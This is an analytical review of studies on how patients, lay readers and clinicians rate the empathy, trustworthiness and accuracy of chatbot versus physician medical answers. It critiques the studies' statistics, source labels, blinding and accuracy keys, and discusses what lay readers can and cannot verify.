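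If participants were split evenly between the two labels, 62% of those shown the chatbot label were excluded. By a rough calculation, the label would have had no effect on trust only if these excluded people had scored the replies about 0.6 points higher than the people who stayed (0.36 divided by 0.62), assuming that the exclusions under the physician label made no difference. That is a large gap on a five-point scale. But if the excluded people thought they were reading a physician's reply and scored it accordingly, the effect of attaching the label would fall from 0.36 points to about 0.14. The published figure is best read as the effect on people who notice a label and accept it. A small notice that most readers miss would presumably change trust much less.

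The exclusions only slightly weaken the comparison of the texts. Under each label, similar numbers of participants remained for the chatbot's and the physicians' replies, and the difference in trust between the two was 0.82 points.

### What the chatbot's replies had more of

Eleven undergraduate research assistants scored the replies for 13 features on a three-point scale, without knowing the sources or the study's aims. Five or six of them scored each reply. The largest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, where physicians averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot scored much higher for attention to the patient's own details, collaborative language, encouragement to follow up, and structure (2.04 against 1.29).

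Chatbot and physician replies differed less in sympathy, in the narrow sense of validation and reassurance, than in hurry and structure. Coders gave the chatbot 1.81 and the physicians 1.19 for validating the patient's feelings, and 1.75 and 1.46 for reassurance. The standardised gap was 1.82 for hurry, 1.38 for structure, 0.79 for validation and 0.44 for reassurance. The chatbot's advantage in "empathy" may therefore come at least as much from seeming unhurried as from kind phrases.

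A physician who writes fifty words will usually look more rushed than a chatbot that writes two hundred. Ruben and colleagues did not match the replies for length, so it is hard to separate the effect of seeming unhurried from the effect of length. The coded features explained 62% of the variation in the empathy scores participants gave physicians' replies, and 22% for the chatbot's replies. Physicians' replies with higher scores tended to have structured advice and a cluster of features that included sympathy, attention to the patient and a lack of hurry. These are correlations with empathy, and the researchers did not test which features raised trust.

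The average scores also don't show that the physician paid closer attention in some exchanges. In one example from the paper, a 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta had read that people who go untreated in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician explained that this figure describes people who never get treatment. The chatbot acknowledged the person's anxiety and recommended a cardiology evaluation, which was already under way, but did not address the figure that had caused the panic.

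Ruben and colleagues suggest that participants may have rated the chatbot higher for using phrases they rarely hear from doctors. If so, the gap in ratings could shrink as such phrases become common. The researchers did not check whether the replies were correct, so the trust scores can't show whether participants trusted the chatbot too much.

### People with cancer as raters of empathy

In *Patient Perceptions of Empathy in Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses*, Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) asked 45 current and former cancer patients to score replies to cancer questions for empathy, whereas participants on paid websites only imagine being ill. Oncology specialists had already scored the physicians' replies and those of an early version of Claude for the 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, so the patients' scores can be compared with the specialists'.

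Patients gave the physicians' replies an average of 2.01 and the early Claude's 3.35, while the specialists had given them 2.24 and 3.51. Patients rated both sources slightly lower than specialists did, but the chatbot's lead was similar, at 1.34 points among patients and 1.27 among specialists. The two groups may still have disagreed about individual replies, since the averages could be the same even if they preferred different ones.

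The 2025 study also has better evidence on length. Claude's replies averaged 192 words and the physicians' averaged 100. Among Claude's replies, each extra 100 words was associated with an empathy rating about half a point higher. At that rate, the difference in length would account for roughly a third of Claude's lead. Among the physicians' replies, extra length made almost no difference. A newer version of Claude wrote replies about 40 words shorter than the early version's and still scored higher, at 3.72. Length probably helped, but it can't explain most of the gap unless it affects ratings much more between Claude and the physicians than among replies from the same source.

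The newer Claude scored highest, at 4.11, after a three-step instruction. The researchers told it to act as an oncology professional, had it pick out the words that expressed the patient's emotion, and then defined emotional and cognitive empathy and asked for a reply high in both. The raters' instructions defined empathy in almost the same words, so Claude, unlike the physicians who had posted on Reddit, had in effect seen the rating criteria.

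The raters knew that the replies came from chatbots and physicians, but they may not have known who wrote each one. They were also an unusual group, since 32 of the 45 were 65 or older, 40 were white and 35 had a university degree. These figures come from the April 2025 supplement. The journal has since published a correction to the article, so anyone quoting the figures should check them against it.

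In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, 64 patients rated GPT-4's answers to 100 real patient questions above an expert panel's for both usefulness and empathy. The patients did not know which answers came from GPT-4. Their average empathy scores were 4.18 for ChatGPT and 2.70 for the physicians, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

### An edited book instead of forum posts

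The chatbot's lead disappeared when the human answers came from a book. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 263 questions and answers from a Chinese guide for people with inflammatory bowel disease. Eight specialists did most of the work on the guide, and 55 other practitioners and five patients contributed. In September 2023 the researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the same questions. Three specialists and three patients then compared each pair of answers.

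They chose ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of 1,578 choices (95% interval 45.9% to 50.9%), which is consistent with an even split. The overall quality scores were also nearly equal, at 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the book. Clinicians had preferred the same generation of ChatGPT in 78.6% of choices when comparing it with physicians' replies on Reddit. The language, disease and raters all differed, but the contrast is what one would expect if ChatGPT had looked better on Reddit because the forum posts were hasty. The researchers also helped ChatGPT here by giving it up to three clarifying prompts when it misread a specialist term.

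Patients had helped to write 20 of the book's answers, mostly on psychological matters, and these scored significantly higher than the chatbot's. The sample is small, but the result suggests that doctors who work with patients can match the chatbot even on questions where its sympathetic style should help it most.

Patients and specialists both found ChatGPT's answers more complete. Patients also scored ChatGPT slightly higher for accuracy, but specialists scored the book higher. This disagreement is weaker evidence that patients miss errors specialists catch than it first appears.

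Yan and colleagues ran many tests, and anyone who does that will find some "significant" differences by chance. A Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the usual 5% cutoff by the number of tests. Four scores from two groups of raters make eight tests, so the cutoff is about 0.6%. The patients' result is well within it, since chance alone would produce such a gap less than 0.1% of the time, but the specialists' result, at 2%, is above it. The researchers dismissed an overall difference in empathy at 3% because of the correction, but still presented the specialists' result as a real difference.

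No statistical correction can make up for having only three patients. The tests treat the questions as the sample, so they show that these three people would probably favour ChatGPT on similar questions, but other patients might not. The specialists co-authored the paper, and the research team had compiled the book, so the specialists may have recognised its answers. The researchers required only the patients not to have read it. Two of the six raters said near the end that they could tell the two styles apart.

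ChatGPT and the book had the same average accuracy score, but 2.4% of ChatGPT's accuracy scores across all six raters were low, compared with 1.1% of the book's. In one exchange, ChatGPT mistook the names of common drugs for the scientific names of mosquitoes and did not change its answer when the researchers questioned it.

Yan and colleagues write that ChatGPT did worse on empathy, and that patients in particular found the doctors' answers more empathetic, but the published average empathy rating is higher for ChatGPT (4.06) than for the doctors (3.99).

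### Messages to working oncologists

*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China. GPT-4 generated its own replies to the patients' messages. A clinician sorted the consultations into 2,364 requests for general explanation, such as what a scan result means, and 1,893 that involved a decision about treatment. The raters were a panel of three oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients in treatment. Two patients rated each consultation.

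| | General: physicians | General: chatbot | Treatment: physicians | Treatment: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients: at least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Patients: at least moderately complete | 84.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| Patients: great or excellent empathy | 61.6% | 56.8% | 70.3% | 16.9% |
| Oncologists: great or excellent empathy | 6.4% | 76.2% | 30.2% | 47.2% |
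| Oncologists: fully complete | 93.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| Oncologists: fully accurate | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |

The patients trusted the chatbot and the physicians equally on general questions. On treatment decisions, they trusted the physicians far more and found them far more empathetic. The oncologists, however, gave the chatbot higher empathy scores in both situations.

The oncologists' accuracy ratings don't fit well with the idea that patients can tell when a chatbot is answering questions it can't handle. On general questions, the oncologists found errors in 7.6% of the chatbot's replies and 4.9% of the physicians', and patients trusted the two equally. On treatment decisions, they found errors in 3.1% and 2.0%, yet patients' trust in the chatbot fell by more than 40 percentage points. The chatbot made nearly twice as many potentially harmful errors on treatment (54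 against 28), but these were too small a fraction of the 1,893 replies to account for the drop.

Bai and colleagues report the opposite pattern for accuracy, with a significant difference on treatment and none on general questions, but their published counts do not support this. A chi-square test, which they say they used, gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the general questions and about 0.1 for the treatment decisions.

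Bai and colleagues tried to hide the source of each reply from patients by showing the replies in random order and removing the chatbot's disclaimers and its advice to see a professional. They left everything else unchanged and report no test of whether patients could guess the source. Each patient rated about 426 consultations, which is enough to learn to recognise two styles. All of them had exchanged messages with oncologists, so they knew how such messages usually read.

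The content of the replies could also have revealed which ones the chatbot wrote. Some of the original messages came from existing patients, who often left out their medical history because their oncologist already knew it. When such a patient complained of nausea, the oncologist could consider whether chemotherapy was the cause, while the chatbot might suggest a change of diet. The chatbot also wasn't given the oncologist's messages, so if a patient's second message answered a question from the oncologist, the chatbot had to reply without the question.

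The attempt at blinding may have lowered the chatbot's ratings if it involved removing phrases such as "Discuss this with your oncologist." An explanation of a blood test can do without that advice, but it may be the most important part of a reply about whether to change treatment, and patients could notice its absence.

The patients may have recognised the chatbot and refused to trust it with decisions, as people in surveys say they would. Or they may have noticed that its replies did not fit the person who had asked, without guessing the source. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, GPT-4 had less information than the physicians, and a chatbot with the full record might do better.

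### When lay and clinician raters agree

Patients and clinicians agree most about which source seems kinder, provided that the human replies are forum posts. Their agreement is less consistent in other comparisons. In a study of thyroid questions that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, patients and surgeons both rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than those written by surgeons. In another study, on lupus, the results differed by language. In Chinese, rheumatologists gave GPT-4 a significant lead of 0.48 points out of ten, while patients saw no clear difference. In English, patients gave it a lead of 1.32 points, but rheumatologists did not.

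Agreement on completeness is common when the question is general, as in the bowel disease study, but "complete" can mean different things. Bai and colleagues asked the oncologists whether a reply left out anything clinically important, and asked the patients whether it dealt with everything the person had asked. A reply can pass the first test and fail the second, which may be why the oncologists found almost all of the chatbot's treatment replies complete and the patients did not. A small study that Ruben and colleagues cite found a split in the other direction. Seventeen rheumatology patients rated chatbot and physician answers about equally for comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot lower on all three. (With 17 patients, "about equally" could hide a sizeable difference.)

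One would expect lay readers and clinicians to differ most on accuracy, since clinicians have knowledge that lay readers lack. A lay reader's accuracy score may partly reflect a general impression of the answer. Across the six raters in the bowel disease study, overall quality correlated at 0.84 with both accuracy and empathy for ChatGPT's answers. In *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists*, patients' empathy scores correlated with the quality scores at 0.81, though the chatbot scoring higher than dentists on both measures would alone produce a high correlation.

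Of these studies, only the one by Yan and colleagues had both patients and specialists score the accuracy of the same answers. The evidence in these studies that patients overlook errors specialists notice therefore comes from three patients and three specialists, and the specialists may have known which answers were from their own team's book.

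## Lay trust in accurate and inaccurate chatbot answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared lay trust in a chatbot's accurate and inaccurate answers. Four physicians judged which answers were accurate, and lay readers then saw the chatbot's answers and some doctors' answers. The journal NEJM AI published the study in May 2025, and the published abstract reports the same main findings as the 2024 preprint.

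### The answers and the readers

The 150 questions came from HealthTap, a telemedicine site with a forum where registered physicians answer subscribers. Six areas, including symptoms, surgery and medication, supplied 25 questions each. The researchers put each question to GPT-3 (text-davinci-2), an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, using its default settings.

The four physicians, from Stanford and UCSF, rated the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer as "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". The researchers combined the ratings and classed 84 answers (56%) as high accuracy and 66 (44%) as low accuracy. They took 30 answers from each group and added 30 of the doctors' answers from HealthTap, for a total of 90.

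Each lay reader saw ten of the 90 answers, chosen at random, along with the questions. The researchers ran three experiments and recruited about 100 different people for each through Prolific. Only eight of the 294 people in the final analysis were 65 or older.

The answers were similar in length, unlike those in the Reddit study. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the accurate chatbot answers 44 and the low-accuracy ones 40, and these differences were not statistically significant. Greater length therefore can't explain a preference for the chatbot's answers.

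One HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described treatment with a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered in one sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Someone who saw only GPT-3's answer would have had little reason to doubt it. The paper includes this exchange but not its accuracy score.

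### Guessing the author

In the first experiment, 98 readers guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the accurate chatbot answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, about the same as chance. Yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5, whether they had guessed right or wrong.

This result makes the later blind ratings more credible, because readers almost certainly couldn't guess the source of these answers. Ayers and colleagues didn't report testing whether their raters could guess the source.

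This result may not carry over to newer chatbots, whose long, tidy and sympathetic answers are easier to recognise than GPT-3's few plain sentences. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) tried something similar in January 2023 with ten exchanges from patients' records, and asked ChatGPT to roughly match the length of the human's answer. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) summarises the result as "weakly distinguishable", which suggests that readers did a little better than chance.

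### Ratings without a source label

In the second experiment, 96 other readers rated the answers without being told who had written them. They marked each answer as valid or not and gave the other ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Accurate chatbot answers | Low-accuracy chatbot answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
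| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| "I understand the response" | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would search for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Readers rated the accurate chatbot answers significantly higher than the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness. They also found both groups of chatbot answers significantly easier to understand than the doctors'. The differences in the last three rows could all be due to chance.

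The gap in understanding may help explain why the doctors did badly. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly on a standard reading-ease formula, but some of the HealthTap replies were muddled in ways that a formula can't detect. One began "2 difficulties with: this question", and another repeated the patient's question before giving advice. Like the Reddit replies, these were forum posts, and PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors probably contributed them voluntarily. Their trust score of 3.85 is therefore a fairly low standard for comparison.

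Before the questions about what readers would do next, the questionnaire included the instruction "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question." The 3.85 for following low-accuracy advice therefore comes from people who were picturing a conversation with their own doctor, and it may well overstate how readily they would follow the same advice from a chatbot.

The published abstract of MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* makes claims beyond what the data show. It describes readers as likely to follow "potentially harmful" advice and to "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention". But the physicians rated how accurate, complete and definite each answer was, not how harmful it was, and nobody judged which of the patients needed medical attention. Readers were also about equally inclined to seek care in response to all three kinds of answer.

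### No significant difference is not the same as equal trust

Readers rated the low-accuracy AI answers 0.21 points higher for trust, on average, than the doctors' answers, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.16, corrected for three comparisons). This is the study's best-known finding, and people often overstate it. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), for example, reports that the preference for AI "held up even when the AI's guidance was incorrect".

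The study also doesn't quite establish the more careful claim that readers trusted the two about equally. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published p-values, runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.47. It includes zero, but also a difference of almost half a point in the chatbot's favour. If differences of up to 0.3 points are too small to matter, the study would fail an equivalence test.

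The interval does rule out the possibility that these readers trusted the low-accuracy answers much less than the doctors' answers. This is the finding that matters to anyone worried about bad advice, and it holds even if readers did not trust the two equally.

Readers trusted the low-accuracy answers 0.20 points less than the accurate ones, but the statistical supplement shows that this difference was not significant (p = 0.16). The differences in validity and completeness were not significant either (p = 0.12 and p = 0.18). These results do not show that readers saw the two kinds of answer as equal. The low-accuracy answers also did not differ significantly from the doctors' answers, and they cannot be equal to both, because the accurate answers were rated clearly higher than the doctors'. The ratings of the low-accuracy answers fell almost exactly halfway between the other two, and the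 experiment was too small to separate them from either.

In the third experiment, 100 new readers saw the same 90 answers, each labeled with an author. Averaged over the three labels, trust ratings were about 4.25 for accurate chatbot answers, 4.01 for low-accuracy chatbot answers and 3.92 for doctors' answers. Readers called about 95%, 88% and 83% of these answers valid, respectively. These figures are very close to those from the second experiment, so the small gap between accurate and low-accuracy answers is probably not due to which readers took part.

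Repeating the study with new readers wouldn't show whether the gap comes from the accuracy of the answers, though. GPT-3 wrote only one answer to each question, so the accurate and low-accuracy answers dealt with different questions. Perhaps the model did better on simple questions, and readers find any answer to a simple question easier to trust. A cleaner experiment would give some readers a correct answer and others an incorrect answer to the same question.

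My best reading of the two experiments together would be a small difference of about 0.2 points, or a Cohen's d of about 0.2.

### The same answers under different labels

Before the third experiment's readers saw any answers, the researchers told each of them that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a "doctor assisted by AI". They chose the label at random, so it was often false. Average trust was as follows:

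| Stated author | Accurate chatbot answers | Low-accuracy chatbot answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.55 | 4.09 | 4.15 |
| AI | 4.10 | 3.93 | 3.87 |
| Doctor assisted by AI | 4.10 | 4.01 | 3.75 |

Readers trusted the accurate chatbot answers 0.45 points more when they thought a doctor had written them than when they thought an AI had, a significant difference. The difference was 0.28 points for the doctors' answers and 0.16 for the low-accuracy answers, and neither was significant. The average of the three, 0.30, is close to the 0.36 that Ruben and colleagues found with Reddit replies.

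Mentioning AI seems to have lowered trust in the doctors' answers. Readers rated answers that doctors had written 4.15 when they were labeled "Doctor" and 3.75 when the label added that AI had assisted, a significant drop. Telling patients that a doctor supervised the AI might therefore reassure them less than a clinic hopes.

Shekar and colleagues found that the "Doctor" label significantly raised trust only in the accurate chatbot answers. They concluded that accuracy and a doctor's name reinforce each other, which would mean that a false label does little to raise trust in bad advice. That conclusion requires a test of whether the label's effect was reliably larger for accurate answers (0.45) than for inaccurate ones (0.16), but their supplement reports only a separate test for each kind of answer. With about 33 readers per label, the difference could be due to chance.

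The researchers also ran 24 overall tests in this experiment, covering eight measures and three kinds of answer. Two were significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce about one. Both concerned trust, and the result agrees with Ruben and colleagues' finding, so I would not dismiss it. Still, the label did not significantly affect whether readers would follow the advice.

### Problems with the accuracy key

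All of these comparisons depend on the four physicians' marks. "Yes" meant that everything in the answer was accurate and up to date, "Maybe" that it gave information that was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, and "No" that it included something inaccurate. The researchers converted these marks to 3, 2 and 1 points and added up the points from all four physicians. A total of 10 or more counted as high accuracy, and 9 or less as low.

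| Marks from the four physicians | Total | Class by score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, Maybe, Maybe | 10 | High |
| Yes, Yes, Yes, No | 10 | High |
| Yes, Maybe, Maybe, Maybe | 9 | Low |
| Maybe, Maybe, Maybe, Maybe | 8 | Low |
| No, No, No, No | 4 | Low |

An answer with one "Yes" and three "Maybes" is a low-accuracy answer, although no physician found anything inaccurate in it. Such marks must be easy to collect on a forum where patients leave out their medical history, since the right advice so often depends on it. An answer that one physician called inaccurate, on the other hand, could still reach 10. (The main text of the paper says that high-accuracy answers had no "No" at all, so it isn't clear where these ended up.)

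The low-accuracy group could therefore contain dangerous mistakes, cautious answers to vague questions, or both. Readers who call these answers valid are overtrusting any dangerous mistakes, but they may be right about answers that are debatable yet reasonable. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers picked 30 answers from the 66, and the worst 30 would make a much harsher test than a random 30.

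The physicians also knew that a machine had written every answer they rated. To check whether this mattered, Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate both GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source. Three of the original four physicians also rated the doctors' answers, knowing the source. With three ratings per answer, the totals ranged from 3 to 9.

| Mean accuracy score | Doctors' answers | GPT-3's answers |
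|---|---|---|
| Six physicians, source unknown | 8.24 | 8.11 |
| Three physicians, source known | 8.12 | 7.00 |

The physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors' answers. Those who knew it scored GPT-3's answers more than a point lower. Both groups scored the doctors' answers about the same, so the second group wasn't stricter in general.

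The lower scores may reflect bias against AI, as Shekar and colleagues say, or physicians who knew that a machine wrote the answers may have checked them more carefully and found real mistakes that a colleague reading quickly would miss. In that case the lower scores would be more accurate. The researchers also did not assign physicians to the two conditions at random, and the original three may already have been unusually sceptical of AI.

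Whichever explanation is right, physicians who didn't know the source of the answers would have produced a very different key. For totals of three ratings, the researchers set the bar for high accuracy at 7. GPT-3's answers averaged 8.11 with these physicians, with a standard deviation of 0.96, so at most about 17% can have scored below 7, however the scores were distributed. In the original key, 44% were in the low-accuracy group. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one "Yes" and two "Maybes" are enough to reach 7, which makes that bar easier to meet than 10 out of 12. But many answers in the low-accuracy group would probably have looked acceptable to a physician who had not been told about GPT-3.

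The blind result also makes it less clear that readers "overtrusted" GPT-3. If its answers were on the whole about as accurate as the doctors', readers who trusted both about equally were not obviously making a mistake. The evidence for equal accuracy is fairly strong, unlike the evidence for equal trust. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy scores runs from about 0.1 points in GPT-3's favour to about 0.35 in the doctors', on a scale with a six-point range. Similar averages can still hide a minority of bad answers, which matter to the patients who get them.

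Physicians gave GPT-3's answers lower average scores than doctors' answers for both accuracy and completeness, whether or not they knew the source, although the differences were not significant when they didn't. These scores, reported in the supplement, contradict the abstract, which states that experts, like lay readers, found the chatbot's answers "more thorough and accurate" than the doctors'.

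The study is still useful despite its flawed key. If half of the low-accuracy answers were really as good as the accurate ones, and readers called 95% of those valid, they must have called about 79% of the faulty half valid to reach 87% for the whole group. If three-quarters of the group were that good, readers must still have called 63% of the rest valid. Under either assumption, readers accepted most of the faulty answers. The key's errors would have made readers seem worse at telling good answers from bad than they were, but they would still have been poor at it.

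### What a lay verdict reveals

The second experiment's figures are enough to calculate how much an answer's chance of being accurate changes once a lay reader has called it valid. Anyone who wants to use lay readers to check a chatbot would need to know this.

Take 1,000 GPT-3 answers, of which 560 are accurate and 440 low-accuracy, in line with the key. Readers call 95% of the first group valid, which makes 532, and 87% of the second, which makes 383. Of the 915 valid verdicts, the share that went to accurate answers is

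532 / (532 + 383) = 58%

Before the reader said anything, the chance was 56%. The reader's approval has added two percentage points.

An "invalid" verdict is more informative, but it is rare. Readers would reject 85 of the 1,000 answers (8.5%), of which 28 would be accurate and 57 low-accuracy, so a rejected answer has only a 33% chance of being accurate. They would fail to reject 383 of the 440 low-accuracy answers.

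The calculation assumes that the key is right, that the 30 answers from each group are typical of the rest, and that the verdict comes from one average reader who sees the answer alone. It also treats 95% and 87% as the true rates. The difference between them was not statistically significant, so the true rates could be equal, which would make a verdict uninformative. They could also be further apart.

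The mix of answers matters as well. If a chatbot were accurate 95% of the time and readers' habits stayed the same, nearly nine in ten of the answers they rejected would be accurate. Lay suspicion would then mostly be a false alarm, and it would still miss most of the errors. (The 95% is only an illustration, not an estimate for any current model.)

### A survey in which more readers noticed

Readers did noticeably better in a study by Denecke and Gabarron. In August 2025, the researchers showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Ten answers were accurate and five were not. Participants used a seven-point scale to say whether they thought each answer was accurate and whether they would follow it.

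For the ten accurate answers, an average of 75% of participants agreed that the advice was accurate and 14% disagreed. For the inaccurate ones, results varied by problem:

| Inaccurate answer about | Disagreed that it was accurate | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
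| Headache with disturbed vision | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |

On average, 58% of participants spotted the inaccurate advice, and 23% accepted it. They were also much less willing to follow it, averaging 3.1 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the accurate answers. If these rates applied to the mix of GPT-3 answers in the calculation above, an answer that a reader agreed with would have about an 81% chance of being accurate, rather than the 58% calculated there. The chance for any answer in the mix is 56%.

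So lay readers do sometimes notice medical errors. But several features of the survey made the errors easier to find, so this result may not apply to ordinary chatbot use.

Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write deliberately inaccurate answers, some of them crude. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and more than three-quarters of participants objected to it. The headache answer suggested eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and more water. That could be right for some people, and more than a third of participants accepted it. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, GPT-3 made errors without being asked to, and these were presumably more often of this plausible kind.

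Participants also saw three answers to each problem, in a fixed order. If the order followed the paper's numbering, they read that chest pain could be a heart attack and needed an emergency call, then saw the inaccurate answer about chest pain on the next page. They would have had a correct answer to compare it with, unlike someone who asks a chatbot one question and gets one answer.

This study's accuracy labels are also less reliable, because the researchers decided which answers were inaccurate without having a clinician check them. They did not ask about participants' education or profession, so some may have had medical training.

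Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people catch false reassurance more easily for conditions they know are dangerous, such as chest pain, than for rashes or heartburn. Their figures don't fit this well, since participants caught the heartburn error most often and the chest pain error tied for least often. The two errors that participants missed most were worded tentatively, while the other three sounded confident. People may find a flat "never" easier to reject than a "probably", but with only five inaccurate answers, this is only a guess.

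### Other experiments with wrong answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 5,151 participants. The researchers varied whether a chatbot's response was correct, its topic (gardening, mathematics or medicine), and the signs of confidence or sources that came with it. Participants rated the response for accuracy and trust, learned whether it was correct, and then rated it again.

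People were more sceptical of answers to medical questions, whichever signs the researchers showed them, so they are not simply credulous about health advice. But general scepticism doesn't by itself help people separate good advice from bad, because a reader who rates every medical answer half a point lower is no better at finding the wrong ones.

Some researchers measure the decisions people make with help from a fallible chatbot. Bean and colleagues, whose study appears in a table in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), gave members of the public a language model as a medical assistant for ten clinical scenarios and scored whether they identified the condition and chose the right place to seek care. These scores don't measure how often people spot a chatbot's mistakes, because a wrong choice might come from believing a bad answer, misreading a good one or leaving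 something out of the question.

Outside medicine, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people come to recognise an unreliable chatbot after several conversations. Participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that always argued for either the correct answer or the wrong one, depending on the participant. The questions were hard enough that students who tried them beforehand got 47% right with two options to choose from, so most participants had little relevant knowledge, much like lay readers facing an unfamiliar medical question.

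When nobody told participants which answers were correct, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. People were harder to persuade of a falsehood than of a truth only when they started out very confident in their own answer. This may partly explain why so many of Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected the advice to ignore heartburn, since many people have had heartburn and have their own ideas about it.

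Participants were much better at telling the reliable chatbot from the unreliable one when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. They then trusted the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Patients seldom get feedback that quickly, and may never find out whether a chatbot's answer was right.

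## What a lay reader can and cannot check in a medical answer

Lay readers in the blind experiment by Shekar and colleagues called 87% of GPT-3's low-accuracy answers valid. Some may have read carelessly, but even a careful reader would have missed the problems if the answers contained no sign of them. A lay reader can judge some properties of a medical answer just by reading it, but needs outside help to judge others.

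### Property by property

Anyone can tell whether a reply is about the question. This catches some errors, such as ChatGPT's confusion of drug names with mosquito species in the study by Yan and colleagues. But a good reply sometimes has to correct the question. One HealthTap user asked whether medical marijuana would interact with two blood-pressure drugs and with a pacemaker that "performs" 87% of an elderly person's heartbeats. The physician replied that pacemakers don't perform heartbeats and only send small electrical signals when the heart fails to contract in time. GPT-3's reply didn't correct the mistake. It stated that there was little research and recommended asking a health care provider. A reader who scores replies on whether they answer the question might well prefer GPT-3's, even though only the physician corrected the user's misunderstanding.

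Readers can also judge whether a reply is courteous and, to some extent, whether they understood it. People sometimes misread a sentence but feel sure they understood it, so some doctors ask patients to repeat advice in their own words. Shekar and colleagues asked readers only how much they agreed that they understood the response.

Readers don't need medical training to spot a contradiction. If a reply calls a headache harmless in one line and an emergency in the next, at least one of those lines is wrong. But a reply can be consistent and still be false. Readers can also compare a reply with what they already know. This may have helped the participants who rejected Denecke and Gabarron's claim that heartburn is never dangerous, but it can't help with a condition the reader has never heard of.

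Facts, doses and probabilities are much harder for a lay reader to check. "Take 400 mg" and "take 4,000 mg" are equally clear, and a reader who doesn't know the drug has no reason to prefer one to the other without outside help, such as the packet. Probabilities are harder still, because even the patient's own outcome doesn't show whether the figure was right. If a patient is told that 2% of people have a certain complication after an operation, they could have it or avoid it even if the true figure were 20%.

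When a medical answer leaves something out, a lay reader has nothing to look up. Another HealthTap user, an American football player, asked how to tape his hands and fingers to prevent injury. GPT-3 suggested taping the fingers together and taping the palms. The physician also warned that tape can roll up into a tight ring and cut off the circulation. Someone who saw only GPT-3's answer would have to think of that danger on their own.

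Shekar and colleagues had physicians score completeness separately from accuracy because an answer can name a correct treatment and leave out the alternatives. A physician can check whether an answer contains everything it should, but a lay reader can mostly check only whether it covers what the patient thought to ask.

Whether advice fits a patient depends on the patient as well as on medicine. One patient, who had had a brain injury four years earlier, asked how to diagnose occipital neuralgia, a nerve condition that causes headaches. GPT-3 described the usual tests. The physician recommended a family doctor or a pediatric neurologist and mentioned that the patient was 17. Her age does not appear in the question as Shekar and colleagues print it, so the physician may have seen it in her profile. A reader with only the printed question and GPT-3's general answer would not know that the patient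 was a teenager or whether her age should change the advice.

### Lung surgery and air under the skin

In the exchange about lung reduction surgery, GPT-3 wrote one cautious sentence, while the physician said no and gave reasons. A lay reader has much more to check in the physician's reply.

| Writer | Statement | What a lay reader could test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | The surgery may improve subcutaneous emphysema | Very little, since "may" fits both improvement and no improvement |
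| GPT-3 | Improvement is not guaranteed | Nothing useful, since this is true of almost any operation |
| Physician | No, the surgery will not fix it | A definite claim that another doctor or a reference work could contradict |
| Physician | The air usually comes from a collapsed lung | The patient may know whether doctors found one, and others can look up the cause |
| Physician | Doctors drain the air with a tube so that the lung can expand again | Whether the treatment makes sense given the stated cause |
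| Physician | The swelling can take days to go, even after the lung has expanded | The patient can watch for this |
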